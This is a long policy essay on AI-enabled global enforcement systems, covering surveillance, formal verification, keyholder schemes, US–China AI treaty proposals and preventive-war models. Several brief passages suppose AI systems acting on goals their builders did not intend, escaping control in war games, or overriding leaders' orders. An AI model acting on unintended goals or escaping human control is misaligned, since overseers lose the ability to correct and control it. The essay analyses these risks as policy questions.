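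The results cover one country before 2021, and suppressing local protests is a much smaller achievement than making a government impossible to remove. They are still good evidence that officials bought the technology when they felt threatened, which is also when they are most likely to misuse it. Later work on exports by the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of domestic unrest. The imports coincided with weakening institutions, but this correlation does not show which caused the other.

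Strong institutions offer only partial protection. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), found that even democracies with a strong rule of law often fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested whether an AI supplier could refuse a government roughly as a soldier can. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

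After negotiations failed, the department designated Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain in March 2026. That label typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). President Trump also banned Anthropic's products throughout the government, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing business with the company. Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. Anthropic denied this, saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

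Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the department could not identify a credible threat and had retaliated against the company for criticising it in public, as Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reported.

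On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the designation was reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained AI models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering asking the full court to review the decision.

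Katsas's worry would apply more strongly to an enforcement system. Any condition that makes a machine refuse an order could also make it fail when people need it, and the case for enforcement in advance depends on failures being extremely rare. A supporter of the Pentagon can also reasonably ask why a private company should decide which lawful things an elected government may do, although "all lawful purposes" offers less protection when that government can influence what the law permits.

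Forethought's 2025 paper counted terms of service among the more durable safeguards, because governments cannot change a supplier's terms on their own. In this dispute, the government punished the supplier instead, and the supplier says it lost billions of dollars in business. A judge stopped part of the punishment, so one of the older checks worked at least partly. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot. It concerned ordinary contracts, and the company could survive losing the department as a customer. A supplier whose only product was the enforcement system would have much less room to refuse.

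### Capture, a widening remit and misreading

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) discusses "existential safety systems", partly autonomous organisations meant to protect the world from existential risks. It warns that people might misuse these systems' power, by accident or on purpose. An enforcement system could go wrong in at least three ways, and a safeguard against one may do nothing to prevent another.

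In a capture, a person gains control of the system and gives it orders it should not follow. Locks on the code and rules requiring several signatures help prevent this.

A system's remit can also widen without anybody breaking a rule. Suppose the system begins by banning one kind of weapon. Officials then add the research that leads to it, since waiting for a finished weapon is too dangerous, and later the unregistered computers that could hide such research. Eventually a political party campaigns to switch the system off. Switching it off would allow people to build the weapon, so someone proposes to treat the campaign as a threat. Each step has a sensible justification and may have the proper signatures. A fixed limit on the remit would prevent this better than requiring signatures, but it would also stop officials from extending the remit to dangers that nobody had foreseen.

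Misreading can happen without any bad motive. Suppose a machine watches eight billion people, ten of whom try to build a forbidden weapon each year. It catches all ten and wrongly accuses only one innocent person in a million each year. Even with this accuracy, it accuses about 8,000 innocent people a year, or 800 for every offender. With no human officer to review the alarms, an autonomous system would act on all of them. It could require more evidence before acting, but it would then miss more offenders. A machine might also stop following its rules because its training gave it goals that its builders didn't intend. Requiring signatures would not protect against that, because the machine would act without them.

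### How much of a narrow remit can anyone prove?

The main reply to these concerns is that builders could limit the machine to stopping a short list of acts, and everyone could check that it did nothing else. Forethought made its support for the nightwatchmen conditional on such guarantees. The proposal needs both monitoring that reveals very little and software that provably stays within its remit.

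Researchers use the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that let information serve an agreed purpose without making it available for other purposes. The usual example is an airport sniffer dog, which shows the guard whether a suitcase contains explosives but reveals nothing about the owner's clothes, letters or medicines. Cryptography can similarly let a computer answer an approved question about records that nobody can read. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests using AI systems as monitors and wiping their memories. Such a monitor could examine a laboratory's files, report only whether it had found a forbidden design, and retain nothing else, which a human inspector cannot do.

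This would be a real improvement on a system that stores everything. But the guarantee limits how much the watcher learns, and a ruler may not need to learn much. If the question changes from "Is this person building a weapon?" to "Does this person support the opposition?", the monitor still answers yes or no and deletes everything else, but its answers now give the ruler a list of dissidents. Privacy technology therefore protects people only if something also controls which questions the watcher may ask.

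Formal verification is meant to supply that control. A specification states mathematically what a program must and must not do, and a computer checks a proof that the program satisfies it on every possible input, including cases nobody thought to test. Until recently, experts needed years to write such proofs for even small programs, but AI systems now write many of them, so the effort required is becoming a weaker objection. The more lasting difficulty is that the proofs show only that a program meets its specification.

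| Part of the system | What a proof could establish | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The code meets its specification on every input | Whether the machine is running that code |
| Specification | The rules do not contradict one another | Whether the rules forbid the right acts |
| Sensors and data | Nobody changed a record after the sensor signed it | Whether the sensor recorded what really happened |
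| Learned judgements, such as recognising a weapon | Some narrow properties, such as the same verdict after tiny changes to an image | Whether the verdict is correct |
| Amendments | No change takes effect without a set number of keys | Who holds the keys, and who can threaten them |

Suppose a proof shows that the machine's drones never fire unless its weapon detector reports a weapon. Even if the proof is correct, "weapon" in it means whatever the detector reports. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a civilisation-ending weapon to check the detector against, and an exact definition that covered weapons not yet invented would be very hard to write. Whoever supplies the detector's training examples therefore has a large influence on what the machine forbids. Someone who controls the sensors can misuse the machine more simply, by feeding it false readings of a weapon that is not there.

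Terrorists could learn what to build from a public list of forbidden designs, so at least part of the specification has to remain confidential. Outsiders can use cryptography to check that the machine is running exactly the rules that a group of inspectors approved, without seeing those rules. But they would still have to trust the inspectors' word that the rules were narrow.

Somebody has to be able to amend the specification, or its mistakes will be permanent. That power could be shared among seven keyholders, any five of whom can change the code. If each has an independent 10% chance of becoming corrupt, the chance that at least five do is about 1 in 5,700, compared with 1 in 10 for a single keyholder. But any three keyholders can block a correction. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing a necessary one, it fails about 2.6% of the time. Requiring more of the seven to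 agree makes it less likely that corrupt keyholders can change the code, but it also makes mistakes harder to repair. The 1 in 5,700 figure no longer holds if one ruler appoints all seven or can arrest their families, because the keyholders are then not independent.

Verification is still worth having because it could make secret changes, ordinary bugs and many kinds of hacking much less likely. A plotter who might once have needed only to alter a line of code would have to corrupt several people openly. The struggle for control therefore moves to the people who write the specification, supply the data and hold the keys. Foreign rivals may not believe the proofs, which is a separate problem.

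### Dividing the power

If people have to control the system, the remaining safeguard is to divide that control among them. The political scientist Daniel Deudney defends this approach in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argues that security is threatened both by anarchy, in which nobody restrains the strong, and by hierarchy, in which a ruler controls everyone else and answers to no one. Republics try to avoid both through institutions that restrain one another. Deudney's main example is the early United States, whose member states gave up the right to fight each other but kept militias that the central government could not easily overpower. The arrangement broke down in the Civil War, but the states had avoided both general war and a common master for more than 70 years.

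Hurwicz also notes that Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner disagreed with Hobbes. They doubted that people always need an outside sovereign to enforce their agreements, and emphasised that members of a group can enforce rules on each other. Mutual enforcement is easier among fishermen who can see each other's boats than among states hiding laboratories, and it responds only after an offence. Where even one offence would be disastrous, defenders of divided power would have to divide the enforcer itself.

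One way to limit this power is to divide the system's tasks among separate bodies. One could run the sensors, another could decide whether an act was forbidden, and a third could command the force. None of them could rule alone. But if all three must agree before the system acts, any one of them can block a needed response. If each wrongly holds back in 1% of real emergencies, the system misses about 3% of them, roughly nine times what the settled galaxy in the earlier example could tolerate over thirty centuries. A majority vote among three independent bodies that each do the whole job would cut this to about 0.03%, and anyone trying to seize power would still have to capture two of them. However, each body would then need its own sensors and judges, which means more surveillance.

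The bodies also must not all answer to the same person. Rulers have long protected themselves by dividing their armed forces. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état* describes research by Erica De Bruin which found that coups succeed less often against rulers who keep presidential guards, militarised police or other forces outside military command. That division protects the ruler because every force still answers to him. Having several enforcement machines from different manufacturers would not help if one president could command them all.

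If one country holds all the keys to the system, a single party may eventually gain most of them by winning the presidency, the legislature and the power to appoint judges. Giving some keys to other countries would make capture much harder. Those countries would want a say in what the system forbids before they accepted a share of control, and some would prefer that nobody built it.

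## Whether states would agree on one enforcer and its rules

States that fear the same danger still have to agree on who gives up what. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the American political scientist James Fearon (1998) divides cooperation between states into two stages. First the states bargain over terms, because there are nearly always several treaties that both would prefer to none but rank differently. Then they have to enforce the treaty they chose, because each may gain in the short run by cheating.

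Earlier scholars concentrated on enforcement, arguing that states which expect to deal with each other for a long time can keep a bargain by threatening to retaliate. For example, two countries leave each other's spy satellites alone because each could shoot down the other's in return. Fearon accepts this, but argues that a long future also makes the bargaining harder. The longer a deal will bind, the more its terms matter, so each side gains more by holding out for better ones.

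Suppose a treaty produces a benefit of 1 each year, and the two sides disagree about who should have 0.2 of it. Each side values a benefit next year at 95% of the same benefit this year. If the treaty lasts five years, the disputed share is worth

0.2 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴) ≈ 0.9

and if it lasts for ever, the share is worth

0.2 / (1 − 0.95) = 4.0

Suppose a side loses 2 by holding out, because it has to live with the danger in the meantime. It would give way over the five-year treaty, but over the permanent one it would hold out if it thought it had a better than even chance of winning. If both sides think so, neither is protected while they wait.

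A permanent enforcer is an extreme case of this. Hardly anyone could cheat on its rules, so enforcement would stop being the problem. But states could no longer hope to evade, renegotiate or leave a deal they disliked, so much more would depend on the terms they first agreed to.

How much harder permanence makes the bargaining depends on how patient the leaders are. To a leader who values next year at 80% of this year, holding the disputed share for five years is worth about 70% as much as holding it for ever, which is a small difference. A president facing an election might be that impatient, but a party that expects to govern for generations might not. States may also compromise more easily when they cannot tell whom a rule will favour a century from now, although they can usually tell whom it favours at the start.

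### The Baruch Plan

States came closest to founding such an enforcer in 1946. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and it offered to give up its monopoly in return for international control. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented the terms to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June.

Most of the plan came from a report that a group including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written that spring. An international authority would own or manage the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Any such plant run by anyone else would be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to guess what its managers intended, as they would if nations owned the plants. The authority would also spread its plants among different countries, so that no government could get far ahead by seizing those on its own soil.

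Baruch proposed adding swift penalties for states that broke the rules, and barring permanent members of the Security Council from using the veto to protect themselves or their allies. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind the earlier report, thought this pointless because the only way to punish a great power was to go to war with it, whatever the voting rules were.

The order of the steps caused as much trouble as the veto. The authority would begin by surveying raw materials, and its control would then spread in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only once the system was working. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory while the United States was still armed.

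Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violators within its own borders, and the Security Council veto would stay. The Soviet Union was secretly trying to build a bomb, and the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check for such a program.

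Soviet officials regarded the proposed inspectors as spies and did not want foreigners running part of their economy. They also expected to usually be outvoted in an authority whose members mostly sided with the United States. The Commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspections of declared plants, which Western governments thought inadequate. The talks broke down in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

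Fearon suggests that his theory may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than the older theory. Both governments had reasons to wait. The Soviet Union could expect better terms once it had a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviets might need as long as twenty years to build one, so Washington felt little need to hurry. But Stalin may have been unwilling to admit foreign inspectors on any terms. In that case, there was no treaty that both sides preferred to having none, and Fearon's model doesn't apply.

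Less intrusive inspection would have answered the complaint about spying, but it would not have settled who should disarm first or whose votes should count. The two sides disagreed at least as much about those questions.

### Plan A

Plan A, the deal at the centre of the AI 2040 scenario, avoids some of Baruch's difficulties by having no common authority. The United States and China would each regulate their own companies, and each could see what the other was doing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team behind the scenario, explains the deal's four principles in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026. Governments would slow AI research down, make it public, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep the progress reversible in case the deal failed.

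Making the research visible starts with tracking the advanced chips that AI needs, which only a few companies design or make. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would send inspectors to the factories and trace older chips through sales records, which the team thinks would locate 98.5% of them. The located chips would all go into data centres that both sides could audit. Companies would also have to publish their research. In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo describes this as transparency about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained AI.

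Anyone who cheated would have only the missing 1.5% to work with. The team estimates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who expects a small hidden cluster to reach one in two years should expect the largest companies to do so in months. That is a good reason to want a deal soon, but it doesn't make the hidden cluster easier to find.

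The threat behind the deal is "mutually assured compute destruction". Both countries would keep building data centres while the deal lasted, so if it collapsed, they could race much faster than before. Work that would have taken a year in 2029 might take a month in 2033. Each side would therefore be able to destroy the data centres the other had built since signing. The new chips could be designed to stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's home territory. Kokotajlo wants carrying out the threat to badly hurt the side that does it, since the victim would presumably respond in kind, so that neither side would do it over a minor dispute such as a tariff.

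*Introducing Plan A* proposes a temporary deal, partly because arms-control treaties have been short-lived. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in 2026. But the scenario ends around 2040 with something much closer to a permanent enforcer. Once people are very sure that their AIs are aligned, governments give the AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear launches, so that an AI could refuse an order from a leader attempting a coup. Each country may give its AIs its own values, and the AIs then bargain among themselves over any conflicts. Plan A therefore postpones the bargain over permanent rules. The delay could help, because both countries would know far more about the AIs by then.

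### Criticism of Plan A

States could know what a rival is doing and still disagree about whether it should stop. The forum post *total research transparency would be nice* describes open research as the main way Plan A's rules get decided. Critics object that the plan contains no procedure for deciding. In the scenario, a practice is off limits when most countries, weighted by their bargaining power, consider it unsafe, but the plan does not explain how anyone would count the weights or how long a dispute could last.

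Kokotajlo illustrates the difficulty with a Chinese company that tries a new method for letting AIs learn on the job. Some people fear that the method will break existing safety techniques. The Chinese regulator approves it, the United States objects, and the two governments "yell at each other". The United States might then threaten tariffs or, if frightened enough, destroy the chips.

One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better design. He added that even hard bargaining between well-informed governments would be better than a secret race. That may be true, but each government would be giving its rival power over much of its economy, and it would want to know beforehand how disputes would end. A procedure for settling them is also hard to design. If both powers have a veto, they can deadlock, and if other countries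 hold the deciding votes, both powers might refuse to sign.

Tom Davidson of Forethought has pointed out that the threat to destroy a rival's chips is a weaker deterrent than nuclear retaliation. A country under nuclear attack has little left to lose by firing back, but a country that destroys its rival's chips can expect to lose its own, so it might let a cheat go unpunished. The threat also becomes weaker as AI becomes more useful. Suppose a country would lose a tenth of everything it values if its chips were destroyed, and all of it if a rival built superintelligence. It should then act only if it thinks the danger is at least 10% likely. Once half of what it values depends on its chips, it should wait until the danger is at least 50% likely.

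Kokotajlo accepts that governments might let a moderately dangerous project go ahead, but expects them to stop an extremely dangerous one. Telling the two apart could be difficult because radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would have to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous, and they often disagree. A country that relied less on AI might also gain by destroying both sides' chips, whether or not any project was dangerous. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, warns that such exposed data centres could invite seizure or sabotage, or be hastily destroyed during a false alarm.

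Friedman's main objection is that monitoring can detect violations but cannot give a state a reason to keep a deal as technology, leaders and relative power change. Plan A would give China access to American research and time to catch up. Those terms would attract Beijing, but Washington might reject the plan because of them. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

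Kokotajlo answers that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in computing power, and that negotiators could add or remove concessions until both sides were satisfied. They might succeed, but this is the bargaining that Fearon describes, and neither side can use better monitoring to work out how much to concede.

The period when both countries would accept a deal may also be short. Kokotajlo expects China to want one when it realises that it cannot catch up, but thinks the United States may be less willing because it is ahead. Critics reply that China may never see itself as losing. Kokotajlo's team has run about a hundred war games, and in some of them the two countries agreed to halt AI development, but usually after an AI had escaped control. Players in a game give up nothing real, so these agreements are only weak evidence that governments would agree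 to a halt.

The team itself puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. According to Friedman, the team also estimates a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. If that risk stayed the same every decade, the deal would have about a 1 in 700 chance of surviving a century intact.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

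The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with many of the procedures that Plan A lacks. The main rule in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would limit AI training runs to 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

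An Executive Council would make the decisions. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree. A technical body would run the system from day to day. It could change some limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. A deadlock would therefore leave the existing limits in place. That is a sensible default for a ban, but it means either country could hold the other to a limit that no longer served its purpose, for as long as both remained in the treaty.

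Neither country would have to trust the technical body, because each would run its own verification programme, using its own intelligence services, and the body would have to share everything it learned with both. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. Inspections of suspected secret sites are the weak point. They would need the consent of the whole Council, so as drafted, either country could block an inspection of itself.

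The rules on force, by contrast, would allow any party to sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build ASI. The party would have to use force only as a last resort, keep it proportionate, explain its aims in public and stop once the threat had gone. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action.

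Baruch wanted to stop the great powers from vetoing punishment. The Institute's draft leaves them a veto over the rules but lets any party use force without a vote. This would prevent a guilty state from blocking an attack, but it would also give a wrongly accused state no chance to prove its innocence to a neutral judge. A nuclear power under air attack might also break its promise not to retaliate.

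The drafters concede that an authoritarian government could abuse parts of the system, including the centralised data centres, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers. They suggest narrow powers, international controls and transparency as safeguards. They also argue that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave a handful of people in control of the first ASI.

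Whether the powers could stay narrow depends on scientific progress. According to the draft, the computation needed to train an AI to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds each year. After ten years at that rate, the same training would take about 1/59,000 of the computation, and inspectors might eventually have to watch home computers. To prevent that, the draft would ban research that makes AI more efficient. Its drafters would accept closer surveillance of thousands of researchers, or perhaps tens of thousands, rather than watch everybody's computers.

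The ban would last until people knew how to build ASI safely, which the drafters think could take decades. They acknowledge that governments lack the political will for the ban today.

### Rules, monitors and force

For any of the three schemes to work, states have to agree on rules, trust whoever checks compliance, and trust whoever commands the force.

| | Baruch Plan | Plan A | The Institute's draft |
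|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the rules? | The states that sign the treaty, then the authority | Each country for its own companies, under pressure from the others | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| Who checks compliance? | The authority's own staff | Auditors from both sides, and anyone who reads the published research | A technical body, and separate American and Chinese programmes |
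| Who can use force? | The United Nations, with no veto for the accused | Each power, against the other's new data centres | Any party with credible evidence |
| How long does it last? | Indefinitely | A decade or two | Until ASI is safe to build |

Better verification mainly removes the need to trust the monitor. If each side can check the other with its own instruments, neither has to believe the other's word or an international body's. Friedman points out that states would still have to trust the first declarations of how many chips exist, and trust the other side not to use inspections to spy. Smuggling is another problem, because a government that does not know where all its chips are cannot prove that it is complying, even if it wants to.

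Verification helps less with agreeing on rules. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the rules China and the United States negotiate will depend largely on which ones they can verify. Better instruments would therefore let the two countries consider more rules, but they would still have to choose among them. The choice might even be harder, because a state that would sign a vague rule it can quietly stretch may have good reason to fight over the wording of one it cannot evade.

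Verification does least to solve the problem of trusting whoever commands the force. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concludes that detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons faces severe political barriers. An enforcer would need such devices, so its forces would be among the hardest things for outsiders to inspect. Even a perfect inspection would show only what those forces could do and perhaps their current instructions, not what their commander would order later.

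Plan A and the Institute's draft reduce this problem by leaving military force with several powers, so that if one abuses its position, another can hurt it. A permanent enforcer that could defeat everyone would offer no such protection. Before letting anyone build it, states would have to trust its commander, or trust limits that the commander could not change.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

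The United States and China have begun to talk, but about much less than a single enforcer and its rules. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in September 2026 to start what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, adds that the dialogue covers both risks and benefits and comes with a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

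States have not agreed that there should be common rules. Euronews reported this disagreement on 19 November in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Better chip monitoring would not resolve the disagreement, because a government that rejects global regulation has no use for a way to verify compliance with it.

Even without common rules, an incident channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Friedman recommends starting with such crisis hotlines, followed by narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. Going by Fearon's argument, these steps would probably be easier to negotiate than a grand bargain, because neither side would be fixing its position permanently.

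States could not have the same right to leave a permanent enforcer. If they moved toward one gradually, the hardest negotiation would come last, and by then one state might be strong enough to build the enforcer without the others' consent.

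## Why a rival might attack before the system is finished

If a government starts building an enforcer without its rivals' consent, they have only until the system works to stop it. They can bomb the laboratories, sabotage supplies or threaten a wider war. Such an attack would be a preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, rather than a pre-emptive war, which it starts because it thinks it is about to be attacked. The builder might therefore face a preventive war even if it had no plan to attack anybody.

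### Why states fight when both would prefer a deal

Suppose two equally strong states quarrel over territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war that would inflict losses of 20 on each side. Fighting is then worth 30 to each on average, so both would do better under any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 30. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that such deals exist under very broad conditions, because war inflicts losses on both sides. Saying that both governments expected to gain from a war therefore explains little. An explanation also needs to show why they could not agree on a deal that would have spared them those losses.

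Secrecy sometimes leads to war. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese knew more about their army's recent reforms, but they could not explain how they planned to win without spoiling the plan. The builder of an enforcement system would have similar reasons to hide its progress.

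Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one of them could later gain by breaking it. A rising state would promise not to exploit its future strength, since the promise might save it from attack today. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states know the promise won't bind the rising state once it is dominant, so the declining state may fight while it still can.

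According to Fearon, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary, even if it never attacked either country. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have held it to the promise. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same reasoning to a race for ASI.

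Better information does not solve this problem and can make war more likely. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned that no concession it could accept would satisfy Hitler. Inspectors who proved that an enforcement system would work might likewise alarm a rival that had hoped it would fail.

Powell also explains why the speed of the shift in power matters. A rising state can keep the peace with a series of modest concessions if power shifts slowly, but if it shifts quickly, the concessions needed today may exceed everything the state has to give, and it cannot credibly promise the rest for later. War follows if power shifts in one period by more than the amount that peace would save. Completing an enforcement system could shift power very suddenly, especially if AI abilities grow in jumps, as Goldstein expects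 in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

### An illustration with numbers

The following model is a simplified illustration in Powell's manner. A builder and its rival divide benefits worth 1 each year, and the system will start working next year. Both sides value a benefit next year at δ times the same benefit this year, where δ is called the discount factor. If the rival attacks now, it has a chance w of winning everything from this year on, and the war costs it c. If it waits, the builder can offer it at most the whole of this year's benefits, which are worth 1. From next year, it receives whatever yearly share s the system's owner leaves it. The rival attacks if

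w/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δs/(1 − δ)

With δ = 0.9, w = 0.4 and c = 1, all present and future benefits together are worth 10, so attacking is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to the rival. If the rival expects a share of 0.05 once the system runs, waiting is worth only 1.45, so it attacks even though the builder has offered it all of this year's benefits. An expected share of 0.3 raises the value of waiting to 3.7, and the rival does not attack. The two options are worth the same at a share of about 0.22.

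Even in the case that leads to war, there is a deal that would leave both sides better off. If the rival received 0.35 every year, starting now, it would have 3.5 in total, compared with 3 from war. The builder would keep 6.5, compared with 6 minus its own costs from war. But from next year the builder could take back most of the rival's share, and nobody could stop it. An enforcer that answered to neither side could guarantee the deal, but the only one being built belongs to the builder.

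The next table keeps the expected share at 0.05 and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Does the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.45 | Yes |
| War costs 5 | −1 | 1.45 | No |
| The system has a one-in-three chance of working; if it fails, the rival gets 0.4 a year | 3 | 3.55 | No |
| The system lasts five years, after which the rival gets 0.4 a year | 3 | 3.31 | No |
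| The rival values next year at 80% of this year | 1 | 1.2 | No |
| The rival's chance of winning is 0.2 | 1 | 1.45 | No |

A cost of 5 is half the value of everything the two states will ever divide, and a rival facing it would wait even if it expected to get nothing from next year on. Like Fearon's model, this one treats the cost of war as a one-time loss, which would matter little to a very patient state. Powell prefers to assume that war destroys part of the benefits in every later year as well, which seems more realistic for a nuclear war.

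A rival that doubts the threat also has less reason to attack. With the original numbers, attacking is the better choice only if the rival thinks there is more than about a 51% chance that the system will work and cut the rival's share to 0.05. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists three things that America's adversaries might doubt: that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use the advantage to crush them. If a rival gave each of these a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, the chance of all three would be only 34%.

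But as the project advances, the rival becomes more certain that the system will work and less able to stop it. Even a rival that is certain gains from attacking only if it has at least a 25% chance of winning. Its chance may have fallen below that by the time it has proof, so a government that fears being too late has some reason to attack on suspicion.

### What permanence changes

A state can put up with being weak for a while if it expects to recover. In the table, the rival has no reason to attack if the system will last only five years, but it does if the system will last for ever. Later years count for less, however. With δ = 0.9, everything after the fiftieth year makes up only about 0.5% of the total value, so a rival would fear fifty years of subjection almost as much as endless subjection. Whether the system lasts for ever or only for decades matters most to governments that give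 the distant future much more weight than this.

The rival's loss of any defence may matter more. In Powell's model, a state that is sure to lose a war still gets a share of the benefits in peacetime, because conquering it would hurt the winner too. If war would destroy a quarter of all benefits, the weak state can hold out for a quarter of them, just above the 0.22 share at which the rival in the illustration prefers to wait. A finished enforcement system could disarm the rival with almost no losses, so the rival would have nothing left to bargain with.

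Whether a state goes to war also depends on what share of a settlement would go to the people who make that decision. Powell describes a ruling faction that fights because victory would improve its chance of staying in office, even though the country as a whole would do better to settle. Ordinary people in a rival state might live comfortably under a foreign enforcer that prevented catastrophes, but their rulers might expect to lose power, which would give them a reason to fight that their citizens lacked.

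A rival could instead try to keep up with the builder indefinitely, but the expense might become a reason for war. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union. He did not doubt that deterrence would work, but he thought that bearing the cost indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". The country paid for deterrence for decades and avoided both outcomes, so the expense of keeping up is probably not enough on its own to make a rich state attack.

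### Missile defence in the 1980s

A builder that only wanted to protect people would still need sensors everywhere and the means to defeat any army, so its rivals would see the same equipment that a conqueror would build. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar argument after President Reagan announced research into missile defence in March 1983. *Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), 1983* describes a plan that combined many layers of technology, some in space, to destroy large numbers of incoming missiles automatically.

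A missile shield that lets some warheads through can still be much more useful to a country that strikes first. Suppose the Soviet Union has 2,000 warheads and an American shield stops 90% of those that arrive. If the Soviet Union fires first, 200 get through and the shield saves hardly anyone. If the United States fires first and destroys 95% of the warheads on the ground, the Soviet Union has 100 left to fire, and only 10 get through.

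In an extract from his speech published by the Center for History and New Media, Reagan conceded that defences paired with offensive weapons could seem to support an aggressive policy. Time's *Reagan for the Defense* reported that the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called the idea "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union". An account published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation says that supporters of deterrence in the United States also thought any ability to defend the whole population would raise fears of an American first strike.

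Reagan tried to reassure the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, when they met at Reykjavik in October 1986. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 11 October, he denied that the United States could, or wanted to, strike first and then block retaliation. He offered a treaty that would abolish offensive ballistic missiles and commit the United States to sharing the benefits of its missile defence. He also recalled that the United States had once been the only nuclear power and had not dictated to the world.

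The State Department's *Cold War* (1986), a record of the final session the next day, shows that both leaders were ready to halve their long-range nuclear weapons in five years and go much further in the next five. Gorbachev wanted tests of space-based defences confined to laboratories during those ten years. Reagan would not agree, and asked why anyone would object to a defence against missiles that no longer existed. But Gorbachev was worried about the years before the missiles were gone, when the shrinking Soviet arsenal would become easier for a shield to stop.

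Reagan could not have guaranteed the offer to share in any case, because it would have been carried out years after he left office and a later president could have refused to honour it. The summit ended without an agreement. Gorbachev later dropped his objection, and the two countries signed a treaty on shorter-range missiles in 1987. The United States shelved the original plan in the 1990s.

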